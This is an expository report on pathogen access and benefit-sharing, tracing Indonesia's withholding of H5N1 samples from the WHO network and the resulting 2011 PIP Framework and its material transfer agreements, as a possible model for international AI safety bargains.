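# Pathogen access and benefit-sharing as a model for trading AI safety cooperation for development gains

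## How flu viruses were shared, and what access and benefit-sharing means

Under pathogen access and benefit-sharing, countries hand over samples of dangerous viruses and bacteria, and those who use the samples give something back, such as vaccines, money or training. The model comes from environmental law, where access and benefit-sharing (ABS) means that a country grants access to a genetic resource on agreed terms, in return for a share of what others make from it. The idea reached public health through influenza. Late in 2006 Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to the World Health Organization (WHO), objecting that companies turned such samples into vaccines that poorer countries could not afford. WHO's member states responded in 2011 with the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework, which ties the sharing of potentially pandemic flu viruses to benefits. In 2025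 they adopted a Pandemic Agreement that extends this approach beyond flu. In December 2026 they were still negotiating the annex that is to set out the details.

People who think about international AI agreements look at this history because some of them propose a similar trade, in which states that accept limits and inspections on AI would get access to AI systems, computing resources or money in return. A few countries, chiefly the United States and China, host the developers of the most capable AI systems, and most others would like a share of the gains. A careless AI project in one country could also endanger people elsewhere, much as an unreported outbreak can. With flu, governments have already tried to exchange a safety measure for a material benefit. The documented history includes a refusal to share viruses, years of negotiation, signed contracts, and a promise of vaccines that no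 flu pandemic has yet tested.

### Why laboratories want the viruses

Flu vaccines go out of date because the virus changes. A few mutations in hemagglutinin, a protein on the surface of the virus, can let a strain evade the antibodies people have from an earlier infection or vaccination. The United States military learned this in 1947, when its seasonal vaccine gave no significant protection against the strain then circulating, as Ziegler, Mamahit and Cox (2018) recount in *65 years of influenza surveillance by a World Health Organization‐coordinated global network*. Larger changes happen when two influenza A viruses infect the same cell and swap whole genes. The pandemic viruses of 1957 and 1968 both arose this way from bird and human flu viruses.

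Since a new flu strain can turn up anywhere, WHO set up a worldwide network of flu laboratories in 1952. It was called the Global Influenza Surveillance Network (GISN) until 2011, when it was renamed the Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System (GISRS). At the start, 25 countries could report data, 21 of them in the Americas and Europe. By November 2007 the network had 121 national laboratories in 92 countries, according to *A Description of the Process of Seasonal and H5N1 Influenza Vaccine Virus* (2007), a WHO draft that follows a virus from clinic to manufacturer. It now has more than 160 in 136 countries, according to *In Memoriam*, a 2026 obituary of the flu scientist Nancy Cox.

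The samples serve two purposes, which Fidler (2008), in *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy*, calls risk assessment and risk management. Risk assessment is the surveillance needed to find out which strains are circulating and whether one of them has become more dangerous. Risk management means acting on that risk, above all by making a vaccine. Both use the same samples, so a government that withholds one to gain a say over vaccines also withholds information that could warn of a dangerous strain.

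### From a patient to a vaccine factory

In 2007, a health worker would take a specimen from someone with flu symptoms and send it to a National Influenza Centre, a laboratory that the government designates and WHO recognises. Staff there tested it, grew the virus in hens' eggs or dog kidney cells, and identified its type, which took anywhere from hours to three weeks. They then forwarded a selection of viruses that were typical of those circulating in the country or that reacted unusually with existing antibodies. The network handled 150,000 to 200,000 specimens a year, and laboratories abroad fully examined about 5,000 viruses from these.

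That examination took place at a WHO collaborating centre. There were four for seasonal flu, in Atlanta, London, Melbourne and Tokyo, and a national laboratory could send its viruses to any of them. A fifth, in Memphis, also examined H5N1 viruses. Scientists at these centres infected ferrets with a strain, drew antibodies from the animals' blood and tested how well those antibodies recognised other strains. If antibodies against last year's virus barely recognised this year's, last year's vaccine would probably work poorly. Because the test works by comparing strains, scientists learn little from one country's strain until they can compare it with strains from the rest of the world.

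Twice a year, in February and September, experts from the collaborating centres and three national regulatory laboratories met to choose strains for a flu season about eight months away. Manufacturers did not attend, because they might have favoured strains that were easy to produce, the legal scholar Kapczynski explains in *Order Without Intellectual Property Law* (2017), a study of the network that draws on interviews with its scientists.

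Manufacturers usually could not use a chosen strain directly, because most of them grew vaccine in eggs and most wild flu viruses grow badly there. Laboratories therefore built a hybrid virus, with six genes from a 1934 Puerto Rico strain that grows well in eggs and two from the new virus. Those two genes code for the surface proteins that the immune system must learn to recognise. H5N1 also kills the eggs, so scientists first had to weaken it using a patented technique called reverse genetics. Only four laboratories did this for human H5N1 vaccines, two of them collaborating centres and two of them regulators.

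The next steps were more ferret tests, growth trials at the manufacturers and the preparation of reagents for measuring doses. *A Description of the Process of Seasonal and H5N1 Influenza Vaccine Virus* estimates that the whole sequence took 28 to 52 weeks for H5N1 and 25 to 50 weeks for seasonal flu. Even a short delay near the beginning could push back every later step.

Under the H5N1 procedure, anyone who wanted the finished hybrid had to sign a material transfer agreement, which protected the rights of the owner of the patent on reverse genetics. The network's scientists told Kapczynski that earlier exchanges, between the country where the patient fell ill and the laboratories abroad, ran on trust and had very few formal rules of any kind.

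### Who paid and who gained

Governments paid for nearly all of the network by funding their own laboratories. WHO officials put the cost of running it at about $56 million a year in 2011, when WHO's budget for it was around $2 million. Before H5N1, WHO gave national laboratories reagents and training but no direct funding. From 2005 it also paid to ship viruses to the collaborating centres when a laboratory asked. Some laboratories in poorer countries, particularly in sub-Saharan Africa, lacked the equipment for the work requested of them.

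Vaccine companies received the hybrid strains free of charge, but they funded the three laboratories that made the seasonal hybrids, supported projects to grow more viruses in eggs, and helped pay for the reagents. They paid almost nothing toward the surveillance on which the rest depended, partly because the network turned down a proposal for industry funding in the early 2000s over concerns about conflicts of interest.

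Virus sharing gave countries that vaccinated against seasonal flu a better vaccine each year, but few poor countries vaccinated on any scale. The world had 350 million doses of seasonal vaccine in 2006 for more than six billion people, and manufacturers in tropical and subtropical countries made less than a fifth of global output, according to the literature review *Seasonal influenza vaccine policy, use and effectiveness in the tropics and subtropics*. The gap persisted in 2022, when high-income and upper-middle-income countries used 97% of the roughly 760 million doses consumed worldwide, according to *Balancing Innovation and Equity*.

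Pandemic vaccine was likely to be even scarcer, because the same factories would have to make it. WHO's *Global pandemic influenza action plan to increase vaccine supply* (2006) was based on the expectation that demand in a pandemic would exceed supply. Some of the early H5N1 vaccines went to the American national stockpile. *Avian Influenza Virus A(H5Nx) and Prepandemic Candidate Vaccines*, a survey of the field, lists one that Sanofi Pasteur made from a 2004 Vietnamese strain and that American regulators approved for the stockpile in 2007. Another, made from a 2005 Indonesian strain, is available only in that stockpile.

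Poorer members of the network got early warning, free diagnostic reagents, training for their scientists and some say in its decisions. Sharing also took little extra work. Ian Gust, a former head of the Melbourne centre, told Kapczynski that national laboratories were mostly doing the diagnostic work anyway and only had to pass on the results. The arrangement was weakest on vaccines. Hay and McCauley (2018), in *The WHO global influenza surveillance and response system (GISRS)*, trace questions about fairness in particular to countries that did not use seasonal vaccine and so got little tangible in return for the viruses they sent. This mattered little while the concern was seasonal flu. H5N1, which killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, raised the prospect of a pandemic in which the countries supplying the virus would be the last to get the vaccine.

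### Access and benefit-sharing

Environmental law had already dealt with a similar complaint. For most of the twentieth century, researchers collected plants, animals and microbes abroad with few formalities and sometimes without local authorities' permission, as Piselli (2022) describes in *International Sharing of Pathogens and Genetic Sequence Data Under a Pandemic Treaty*. In the 1980s, governments of species-rich countries began to object that foreign firms were making money from what they took. Under the resulting bargain, countries in the global South would get a form of property right over their biological resources and commit to protecting species and ecosystems, on the theory that some of the income would fund conservation.

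The Convention on Biological Diversity of 1992 put this into a treaty. Its core for present purposes is Article 15, *Access to Genetic Resources*, which rests on three ideas:

- Sovereign control: each national government decides who may have access to the genetic resources in its territory.
- Prior informed consent: whoever wants the resource must first obtain that government's permission, and the government must know what it is agreeing to.
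- Mutually agreed terms: the two sides settle the conditions between them, including how they will share research results and commercial benefits "in a fair and equitable way".

The same article also obliges governments to try to make access easier for environmentally sound uses, so it was not meant to let them block all access.

The Nagoya Protocol, a supplementary treaty of 2010, spells out the benefit-sharing half. Its annex lists possible monetary benefits, such as a fee per sample, milestone payments, royalties and joint ownership of patents, and non-monetary ones, such as joint research and help in building local capacity. The Protocol had 138 parties by November 2022, compared with 196 for the Convention (Rizk, Strobeyko and colleagues, 2022, *What Are the Options?*). Two of its provisions bear directly on disease. Article 8(b) requires parties to take account, in their national laws,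 of health emergencies and the need for quick access to both the resource and the benefits. Article 4 allows a specialised international agreement to replace the Protocol for a particular class of resources.

It is debatable whether this scheme covers viruses. The Convention's wording favours including them, because its definition of genetic material includes material of "microbial" origin. Piselli treats it as fairly uncontroversial that pathogens are covered, and the European Union and many other parties take the same view. Pharmaceutical companies dispute it. Fidler gives the best reason for doing so, which is that the Convention's purpose is to conserve things that countries have looked after and want to keep, and nobody wants to conserve bird flu.

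The practical problems with applying these rules to flu may matter more than the legal ones. Under the Convention and the Protocol, each user by default negotiates separately with each provider. A firm looking for a useful plant extract can wait for those negotiations to finish, but a vaccine maker responding to an outbreak cannot. It is also hard to decide which country's contribution should be rewarded, because a flu vaccine strain is chosen by comparing it with thousands of others.

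The International Health Regulations of 2005, WHO's binding rules on outbreaks, require states to report any human case of a novel flu virus such as H5N1 and then to keep sending WHO "timely, accurate and sufficiently detailed public health information". But they do not expressly require states to send samples, and lawyers have disagreed over whether they imply a duty to do so.

### The parts of a linked bargain

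Before 2006, the flu network asked for viruses without conditions. Access and benefit-sharing works by issue linkage, which makes agreement on one matter depend on agreement on another. According to *Issue linkage and international cooperation* (Poast 2013), political scientists credit linkage with making a deal more likely and giving states a reason to stick to it. The paper also notes that there was little direct evidence for either claim beyond some suggestive case studies and a few indirect tests.

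Economic theory supports linking issues only under certain conditions. If two governments cooperate on one issue, and the fear of losing that cooperation is more than enough to keep both honest, the extra deterrence can sustain a second agreement that would collapse on its own. But *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation* also models cases where the issues are complements and linking them makes cooperation harder. Governments may then do better to assign the issues to separate agencies.

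In a linked bargain, one side holds something that others need. For flu, this must be a current strain. The holder must also be able to make a credible threat to withhold it, which is harder when withholding hurts its own people too. A country that keeps its viruses at home loses foreign laboratories' analysis of its own outbreak. In return for sharing, the holder receives doses, money, technology, or some mixture. A contract fixes who owes what to whom, and it matters who signs because governments hold the viruses while private companies make most of the vaccine.

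When the exchange is carried out, the country supplying the virus is at a disadvantage because it delivers first. It sends the virus at the start of an outbreak. Any vaccine it receives in return arrives half a year or more later, from a factory in a country whose own population is by then demanding it.

The remaining part is each side's outside option, the best result it can get without the deal. A vaccine maker may find a similar enough strain in a neighbouring country, or work from the virus's genetic code without a sample. A country with a sought-after virus may do better by selling one company access to it than by pooling the virus with those of other countries. The better a party's outside option, the less it will give up to keep the deal.

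## Indonesia's refusal to share H5N1 samples

H5N1 reached Indonesia's poultry in 2003, and doctors there identified the first human cases in July 2005. In May 2006 eight members of one extended family in Sumatra fell ill and seven of them died. Scientists suspected that the relatives had infected one another, which raised fears that a pandemic was beginning. Raveché, in *International public health diplomacy and the global surveillance of avian influenza*, reproduces WHO's count of confirmed human cases as it stood at the end of 2007:

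| Year | Indonesia: cases (deaths) | World: cases (deaths) |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 20 (13) | 98 (43) |
| 2006 | 55 (45) | 115 (79) |
| 2007 | 41 (36) | 83 (55) |

Indonesia had almost half of the world's known H5N1 cases in both 2006 and 2007. Until late 2006 it sent samples abroad as other countries did. Then it stopped, and for the next four years it shared viruses only occasionally while WHO's member states negotiated new terms.

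### Indonesia's grievances

The government explained its refusal in Sedyaningsih and colleagues' *Towards mutual trust, transparency and equity in virus sharing mechanism* (2008), whose four authors include Siti Fadilah Supari, the health minister who ordered the halt. CIDRAP News' *Indonesia details reasons for withholding H5N1 viruses* (2008) recounts the article closely. The officials write that from July 2005 to the end of 2006, Indonesia sent all its clinical specimens to two laboratories in the WHO network, the United States Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and Hong Kong University. In April 2006, foreign scientists began presenting analyses of these viruses at international meetings without asking or telling Indonesia. Others offered Indonesian colleagues co-authorship only when the papers were nearly finished.

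This treatment fell short of what WHO had promised in its March 2005 guidance. WHO had said that its reference laboratories would ask the originating country before publishing results, and that there would be "no further distribution of viruses/specimens outside the network" without that country's permission.

After the deaths in Sumatra, foreign critics complained that Indonesia was releasing genetic data only to a small circle of scientists linked to WHO and the CDC. The government thought this unfair and had all its H5N1 sequences put into GenBank, a public database. It also decided that its own laboratories would confirm human cases from then on, though it kept sending samples to the CDC for risk assessment and making vaccine strains.

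Indonesia was meanwhile struggling to buy medicine. The National Academies' *The Development of the PIP Framework* (2019) records a workshop account by Makarim Wibisono, an Indonesian academic who took part in the later dispute. He said that a delegation led by the health minister asked WHO for a stockpile, and WHO replied that it had no process for supplying countries directly. The manufacturer of the antiviral drug oseltamivir then told Indonesia it would have to wait two years because other buyers had ordered in advance.

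A planned Australian vaccine was the final grievance that led Indonesia to stop sharing samples. In August 2006 WHO advised developers to cover the group of H5N1 viruses then circulating in Indonesia, according to *Pandemic vaccines*, an article in an Australian medical journal. Late that year a journalist confirmed to Indonesian officials that an Australian company, CSL, was planning a vaccine from a virus that Indonesia had given to the WHO network. CSL announced the vaccine in January 2007 and said it could vaccinate all 20 million Australians within six months, according to Reuters' *Indonesia ban risks WHO flu protection system* (2007). CSL added that Indonesia was free to approach it and the Australian government for access, but had not done so.

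WHO's laboratories may have broken the 2005 guidance, but this is less clear than the Indonesian officials suggest. Passing a country's virus to a company without permission looks like a breach of the quoted wording. For decades, however, the network had given vaccine strains to any manufacturer that asked, and these were normally laboratory hybrids, which the promise about "viruses/specimens" may not have covered. WHO declined to comment on the officials' article. Irwin (2010), in *Indonesia, H5N1, and Global Health Diplomacy*, accepts that some of the network's practices violated WHO's own guidelines, and adds that WHO later changed them.

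Patents added to the resentment. According to Fidler, WHO acknowledged that applicants had sought patents on modified versions of H5N1 samples without the consent of the countries that supplied them. In *Indonesia fights to change WHO rules on flu vaccines*, Hammond (2009), who openly sides with Indonesia, counts the international patent applications for flu vaccines that mentioned H5N1 in their claims, finding one before 2006, five in 2006, eleven in 2007 and seven more by September 2008. Two of WHO's collaborating centres, the CDC and the Memphis laboratory, had also made claims over viruses from the network. Most of the applications came after Indonesia had stopped sharing, so they better explain why it kept refusing than why it first stopped.

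### From the halt to the World Health Assembly

Wibisono dates the minister's announcement to December 2006, while the officials' article puts the decision in January 2007. David Heymann, WHO's acting assistant director-general, told reporters in February that WHO had received no virus from Indonesia since the end of 2006, according to CIDRAP News' *System for global pandemic vaccine development challenged* (2007). By then, Indonesia was talking to the American drug company Baxter about a vaccine for its own population. The two signed a memorandum that month, but Baxter told Gerhardsen, in *Indonesian Avian Flu Stance Reveals Potential Weakness In Global System* (2007), that it gave the company no exclusive rights to the viruses.

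On 16 February 2007, when Indonesia had recorded 81 cases and 63 deaths, its health ministry and WHO issued a joint statement. Indonesia agreed that rapid sharing of samples was necessary for global health security and said it would resume sharing. WHO endorsed Indonesia's talks with drug companies and agreed to look for ways to distribute pandemic vaccine more fairly, including contracts to accompany virus transfers. The statement failed because it did not settle which side would act first. Heymann hoped for samples within a week or two, but Supari said sharing would begin only once the new arrangements were in place (Fidler 2007, *Indonesia's Decision to Withhold Influenza Virus Samples from the World Health Organization*). In mid-March she dismissed a letter from WHO as "just an agreement in principle" and asked for something legally binding (CIDRAP News, *Indonesia wants legal pact on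 sharing H5N1 samples*).

A second attempt came on 27 March, after two days of talks in Jakarta. Supari announced that Indonesia would send samples immediately. News agencies reported that in return WHO would give no viruses to companies without the source country's permission. CIDRAP News' *WHO, Indonesia reach accord on virus sharing* (2007) notes that WHO's statement was vaguer, referring to sharing viruses with manufacturers "after consultation with" the minister. Consultation would not necessarily give Indonesia the power to refuse, which was the point in dispute.

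In April, WHO awarded grants of up to $2.5 million each to Indonesia, Vietnam, Thailand, India, Brazil and Mexico to help them make flu vaccine, using $10 million from the United States and $8 million from Japan, according to CIDRAP News' *Six countries to get grants for flu vaccine production* (2007). The Indonesian manufacturer BioFarma started its project that September. Fidler judges that the $18 million did nothing to end the stand-off. A new factory would take years to build and might not succeed, and the grant gave Indonesia no claim on the vaccine that companies elsewhere were already making from its virus.

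In early May Indonesia had still not properly resumed sharing samples. Soendoro, an Indonesian health official, said that if the country started again without a guarantee of change, it would only have to stop again and take the blame (Oneindia, 2007).

The dispute then went to the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's member states. More than 20 countries there asserted rights over viruses from their territory, according to CIDRAP News' *Virus ownership claims could disrupt flu vaccine system* (2007). After almost a week of bargaining, the Assembly adopted resolution WHA60.28 on 23 May 2007. It committed members to two aims at once, the "timely sharing of viruses and specimens" and the "fair and equitable sharing of the benefits". Most of the text consists of tasks for WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan:

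- set up an international stockpile of vaccine against H5N1 or similar viruses
- work out guidelines for distributing pandemic vaccine fairly and at affordable prices
- convene a working group to draft standard terms for passing viruses from countries to laboratories, and from laboratories to third parties
- commission an expert report on patents over flu viruses and their genes
- call an intergovernmental meeting to consider the results

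Assembly resolutions do not bind member states, and this one did not settle the legal dispute. It recognised states' sovereign right over their biological resources, as Indonesia wanted, but also reaffirmed their duties under the International Health Regulations, which was the United States' position. Indonesia gained a process that formally put virus sharing and vaccine access on the same agenda.

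### Four more years of talks

The working group met in Singapore at the end of July 2007. Indonesia presented a detailed proposal for transfer contracts, better access to vaccines and new rules for WHO's laboratories, but the group reached no consensus. In August Indonesian officials said they would keep withholding samples until a formal system guaranteed fair access to the vaccines. Heymann accused Indonesia of "putting the public health security of the whole world at risk".

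At the next round, in Geneva in November, governments provisionally acknowledged a breakdown of trust in the network. They asked WHO to set up a system for tracking each virus and an independent group to oversee it. Indonesia insisted on a standard contract for every sample leaving the country, limiting the recipient to diagnostic use and requiring Indonesia's permission for anything commercial. The United States objected that such terms would weaken companies' incentive to develop vaccines. Hammond points out that American government agencies routinely used detailed contracts when sending flu viruses to one another. By the end of the year the United States had accepted the principle, under the name "standard terms and conditions".

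Relations outside the meetings got worse. In 2008 Indonesia halted work at a United States Navy medical laboratory in Jakarta that had analysed biological samples for decades. The laboratory's agreement with the government had expired in 2006, and attempts to renew it had failed over the same issue of transfer contracts. In May 2008 Indonesia promised to put its genetic sequences into a new international database, but it still refused to send most of its viruses.

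By May 2009 negotiators had a draft framework but had not settled the points that mattered most commercially, including whether a contract would bind a third party to whom the recipient passed the virus, what a country could do if someone used its virus for another purpose, and who could own patents. By then Indonesia had recorded 141 cases and 115 deaths. Hammond reports that a refrain among European Union delegates in late 2008 was "We need their virus, they need our vaccine ..."

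In April 2011, governments in a working group agreed on the text that became the PIP Framework, which works through standard contracts. Even then, they argued over whether to mention the Nagoya Protocol, which they had just negotiated. Intellectual Property Watch's *WHO Members On Verge Of New Framework For Pandemic Flu Response* (2011) describes "enthusiasm and relief" when the Assembly took up the text the following month.

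### Whether Indonesia was within its rights

Indonesia based its claim on the Convention on Biological Diversity. Fidler rejects the analogy between H5N1 and the plants and traditional knowledge that the Convention was meant to protect. One reason is that nobody wants to conserve bird flu. Another is that local people had looked after the plants and knowledge, whereas H5N1 had invaded Indonesia and nobody there had cultivated it. When the Convention's members discussed bird flu, they treated it as a threat to wildlife. Finally, a flu virus becomes useful to humanity when it is shared widely, and a national veto makes that harder.

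These arguments concern the Convention's purpose, and a definition that expressly includes microbes counts against them. Irwin cites the scholars Stevenson and Cooper, who think Indonesia's claim fitted the Convention's spirit because poor countries were once again supplying the raw material for products they could not afford. Ownership is also hard to assign, because wild birds carry H5N1 across borders. If a traveller with ordinary flu caught H5N1 abroad and the two viruses combined, it would be unclear which country owned the new virus. CSL used this point against Indonesia, arguing that a strain's country name records only where someone first isolated it.

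The second legal dispute was over whether a virus sample counts as the "public health information" that governments must give WHO under the International Health Regulations. The regulations took effect on 15 June 2007, half a year after Indonesia stopped sharing samples. Indonesia had some obligation even before then, since a state that has accepted a treaty must not defeat its purpose before it enters into force.

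The American delegation told the Assembly in May 2007 that every country had to share "data and virus samples on a timely basis and without preconditions". Chan likewise said that countries withholding bird flu viruses would fail to comply with the Regulations. The argument, as Fidler sets it out, is that the Regulations exist to stop the international spread of disease, and nobody can judge the danger of a flu virus without examining it. In 2006 the Assembly had also urged members to send WHO both information and "relevant biological materials" on new flu strains. On this reading the duty covers only samples for risk assessment, so governments would remain free to negotiate over vaccines.

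The opposite reading relies on the ordinary meaning of "information", which is facts and knowledge. The Regulations list examples, including laboratory results and the number of deaths, but not samples. They use a separate term, "biological substances", in a clause about transport. An earlier draft would have required states to hand over "materials and samples" when they suspected a deliberate release, but the negotiators left out even that requirement. The 2006 appeal for information *and* biological materials arguably supports this reading too, because there would be no need to mention materials if "information" already included them.

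In February 2007 Fidler concluded that withholding samples would not violate the Regulations. A year later he presented both readings and left the question open. The wording seems to favour Indonesia, since the drafters wrote "samples" where they meant samples. But it does not excuse Indonesia's later conduct, because the duty to report human cases is explicit. Hammond, who is sympathetic to Indonesia, records that from 5 June 2008 it reported confirmed cases only periodically.

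WHO never tried to enforce its interpretation. Irwin explains that neither its officials nor its member states wanted to punish a member the first time they used the newly revised Regulations. WHO also had little means of enforcement, because the dispute procedure was weak and it cannot override a government. Garrett and Fidler (2007), in *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic*, warned that frustrated countries might take the matter to the United Nations Security Council. Irwin thinks this was never likely, partly because China, a permanent member, was wary of letting disease justify interference in a state's affairs.

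### "Viral sovereignty"

The harshest public attack was *When “Sovereignty” Risks Global Health*, a 2008 Project Syndicate opinion article by the American diplomat Richard Holbrooke and the science writer Laurie Garrett. They used "viral sovereignty" to mean the idea that a deadly virus belongs to the nation where it turns up, even though it can cross borders and threaten everyone. They called the idea "dangerous and morally reprehensible" and urged political leaders to act against it.

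Garrett had been more conciliatory a year earlier. She and Fidler called the refusal distressing but acknowledged that existing plans protected only a few rich countries. They proposed that wealthier governments fund a Hong Kong stockpile of more than 500 million doses of regularly updated vaccine.

Flu scientists worried mainly about precedent. If countries could claim rights over pandemic strains, they could do the same with the seasonal strains used in millions of doses every year. Doris Bucher, whose New York laboratory made most of the seasonal vaccine strains, told CIDRAP News that fees or royalties would slow the process and make vaccines more expensive.

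In September 2008, two Indonesian diplomats in Geneva replied to the critics in *International solidarity secures global health* (Somantri and Siahaan, 2008). They wrote that viral sovereignty meant the affected country could decide who studied its virus, follow where the samples went and receive part of the benefits, and that it did not mean refusing to share. They compared the existing system to borrowing a bicycle, repainting it and selling it back to its owner at a higher price. They also noted that Europe and North America had 90% of the world's capacity to make flu vaccine and 10% of its people.

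The diplomats had a strong argument about vaccines. They were less convincing when they said that, because Indonesia now had its own high-containment laboratory, global health was not at risk. A good national laboratory could detect mutations, but it did not give scientists abroad the viruses they needed for their comparisons.

The United States also held viruses back. According to Hammond, its military collected flu viruses in dozens of countries and in 2006 passed only 120 of them, about 1.5%, to the WHO network.

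### How much Indonesia withheld, and with what effect

Holbrooke and Garrett wrote that since 2005 Indonesia had shared samples from only two of more than 135 infected people. This figure cannot be right for the whole period. The officials' article says Indonesia sent specimens from every case until the end of 2006, by which time WHO had counted 75 cases. CSL also could not have made its vaccine if Indonesia had shared almost nothing. Holbrooke and Garrett may have meant only the period after the halt.

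Even for that period the counts are hard to reconcile:

- Irwin says the network received three samples after the Jakarta meeting of March 2007.
- Heymann spoke in August 2007 of three specimens since May, which may be the same ones. They contained only fragments of virus and were useless, he said, according to WATTAgNet's *Indonesia criticised for not sharing H5N1 samples* (2007).
- In September 2007 Indonesia sent samples from two people who had died in Bali.
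- In February 2008 it sent 12 more, after assurances about its rights to any resulting vaccine.
- In 2009, Irwin reports, it sent none, including none of the H1N1 virus that caused that year's pandemic.

Some of these figures may count patients and others sample tubes, but all of them suggest that WHO's laboratories received live virus from only a minority of the people who fell ill with H5N1 in Indonesia after 2006.

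The network's loss of access to most viruses from the country with the most cases is well documented, but the consequences are largely inferred. CSL said vaccine development would slow down. Ian Barr of WHO's Melbourne centre said that Indonesia itself might find it harder to get a vaccine if the virus changed. These were reasonable forecasts by people who knew the work, although CSL had a commercial interest in getting viruses for free. The critics did not point to a dangerous mutation that the laboratories had missed or a vaccine that had come late. H5N1 did not start a pandemic in these years, so nobody found out how much harm the gap would have done in one. Withholding the samples may still have been a bad risk to take, since a pandemic was unlikely but could have done enormous harm.

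### Why the threat worked

Indonesia's H5N1 samples were scarce and went out of date. Older strains from Vietnam were available, and Baxter was testing a vaccine based on one. But WHO wanted vaccines that also covered the Indonesian group of viruses, and only fresh samples could show whether those viruses were becoming able to spread between people. No court or international body could make Indonesia hand over the samples. Elizabeth Haanes, a patent lawyer, told CIDRAP News that a country would struggle to enforce its claims in court, but that such countries held "the trump card because they have the viruses". Fidler makes the same point with the saying that possession is nine-tenths of the law.

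Indonesia also had fairly little to lose by refusing. It gave up foreign analysis of its own outbreak, which mattered in a country where about four in five known patients died, but it gave up little vaccine because it had never expected to get any in time. The new laboratory and the talks with Baxter reduced the loss further. A country that benefited more from the network would have had more to lose, so its threat would have been less credible.

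Other governments feared the refusal would spread. China had held back flu viruses for a time in 2006, complaining that Western scientists took credit for Chinese discoveries. In January 2007 Thailand's representative told WHO's executive board that poor countries sent their viruses to rich ones, and "when pandemic occurs, they survive and we die". Two months later Thailand said it too would attach conditions to its samples, CIDRAP News reported. John Lange, who was on the American delegation, recalled that senior officials in Washington worried about a catastrophic pandemic if more countries stopped sharing.

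Very few other developing countries joined Indonesia in withholding samples. Irwin argues that they still benefited from sending their viruses and had no need to join once Indonesia had put the issue on the agenda. They could gain from its refusal without giving up the benefits of sharing. This limited the pressure on the vaccine-producing countries, which could get viruses from everyone else while the talks dragged on for four years.

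In *One world, one health*, a 2017 discussion among infectious-disease researchers, Horby credited Indonesia with forcing people to think about sharing benefits fairly. Some of what followed might have happened without the refusal. WHO had published its plan to expand vaccine production in 2006, before the halt. Fidler describes the American and Japanese grants as an independent effort, though Raveché sees them as an inducement to Indonesia. The transfer contracts are easier to trace to the refusal. The network had operated without them for half a century, Indonesia made them a condition of sending more samples, and the United States opposed them until late 2007.

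## How the 2011 Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework works

Indonesia's health minister had asked for something legally binding during the dispute, but the PIP Framework is only partly binding. The World Health Assembly adopted it by resolution on 24 May 2011, under the article of WHO's constitution that allows the Assembly to make recommendations. WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness Framework* (2011) mostly sets out what governments "should" do, and a government that ignores it breaks no treaty. But its annexes contain two model contracts, SMTA1 and SMTA2, which bind the laboratories and companies that accept them. Lange, who had been on the American delegation, told the National Academies workshop that "the beauty of the PIP Framework is that it is not a treaty", because governments had avoided a cumbersome treaty process and still ended up with contracts.

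The framework is meant to put virus sharing and benefit sharing "on an equal footing", but the two commitments differ in legal force. Governments have made a political commitment to share viruses, so a country that withheld its samples today, as Indonesia once did, would be disregarding a recommendation. Vaccine manufacturers sign contracts with WHO and could face arbitration if they withheld vaccine they had promised. The framework also leaves the earlier legal dispute unsettled because, like the 2007 resolution, it both recognises states' sovereign rights over their biological resources and reaffirms their duties under the International Health Regulations.

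### Which viruses it covers and who sends them

The framework applies to H5N1 and to other "influenza viruses with human pandemic potential". To qualify, a naturally occurring virus must have infected a person, and its hemagglutinin must differ from that of seasonal strains in a way that suggests it could cause a pandemic. The framework excludes seasonal flu viruses and any other pathogen in a patient's specimen. Laboratories could therefore keep exchanging seasonal viruses for the yearly vaccine without the contracts that flu scientists had feared would slow the exchange.

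For the viruses it does cover, the framework lists what counts as "PIP biological materials":

- specimens from patients, and from animals if a country chooses to send them to the network
- live virus that a laboratory has grown from a specimen
- the hybrid vaccine strains that the network's laboratories build
- RNA taken from a virus, and DNA copies that cover at least one whole gene

The list does not include sequence data, a gap that has grown more important as laboratories learn to work without samples.

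Governments should send these materials from every case, "as feasible", in a "rapid, systematic and timely manner". A country's National Influenza Centre, or another government-authorised laboratory, sends them to a WHO collaborating centre or H5 reference laboratory of the country's choice. The shipment should include viable virus and the clinical information needed to judge the risk.

A country that sends the material also consents to others passing it on and using it, including companies, as long as each recipient accepts the relevant contract. Indonesia had wanted to approve each commercial use separately. Under the framework, governments give up that veto in return for fixed conditions on everyone who receives the virus. They may still supply a company directly, as Indonesia considered doing with Baxter, provided they also supply the same material to WHO's laboratories as a priority.

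### SMTA1: the rules for laboratories

SMTA1 covers every transfer inside the network. Laboratories accept it when they accept WHO's terms of reference, so they do not normally sign a separate document for each shipment. The contract was to run until the end of 2021 and then renew automatically until the end of 2031, unless the Assembly decided otherwise.

Several of its clauses answer complaints that Indonesian officials had made:

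| Complaint | What SMTA1 requires |
|---|---|
| Foreign scientists presented findings without involving Indonesia | The receiving laboratory must actively seek to involve scientists from the laboratory that sent the virus, both in the research and in writing it up |
| Indonesian scientists got too little credit | Publications and presentations must acknowledge the laboratories and countries that contributed |
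| Network laboratories claimed patents over viruses | Neither sender nor recipient "should seek to obtain" intellectual property rights on the materials |
| Viruses reached companies without the country's knowledge | Laboratories must record each shipment in a tracking system, and may pass materials to outsiders only if these have signed SMTA2 |

The patent clause is weaker than the others because it uses "should" where they use "shall". It also does not affect rights that laboratories obtained before the framework. The tracking system, the Influenza Virus Traceability Mechanism, is a public online database, so an official in Jakarta can look up where a virus went. During an emergency, WHO's director-general may relax the recording rule for the pandemic strain so that paperwork does not delay laboratories.

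Enforcement is mild. If two laboratories cannot settle a dispute, either can take it to the director-general, who makes recommendations and reports to the Assembly. After a serious breach, the director-general may suspend or revoke the laboratory's place in the network. A collaborating centre would then lose its WHO status and its regular supply of viruses from abroad.

### Why companies owe benefits to WHO

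SMTA2 covers transfers to anyone outside the network, including drug companies, biotechnology firms and universities. Only WHO and the recipient are parties to it, so the country where the patient fell ill has no contractual claim to any vaccine. Donated or reserved doses go to WHO, which is to distribute them "based on public health risk and need".

This differs considerably from the Convention on Biological Diversity, under which the provider of a resource negotiates its own share. The Framework's approach suits flu better because the strain that scientists pick for a vaccine may not come from the country with the worst outbreak. If each provider had its own claim, a country that supplied the chosen strain could receive millions of doses while a poorer neighbour that had sent equally informative viruses received none. A single contract also lets a company agree terms with WHO years before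 anyone knows which virus will cause the next pandemic.

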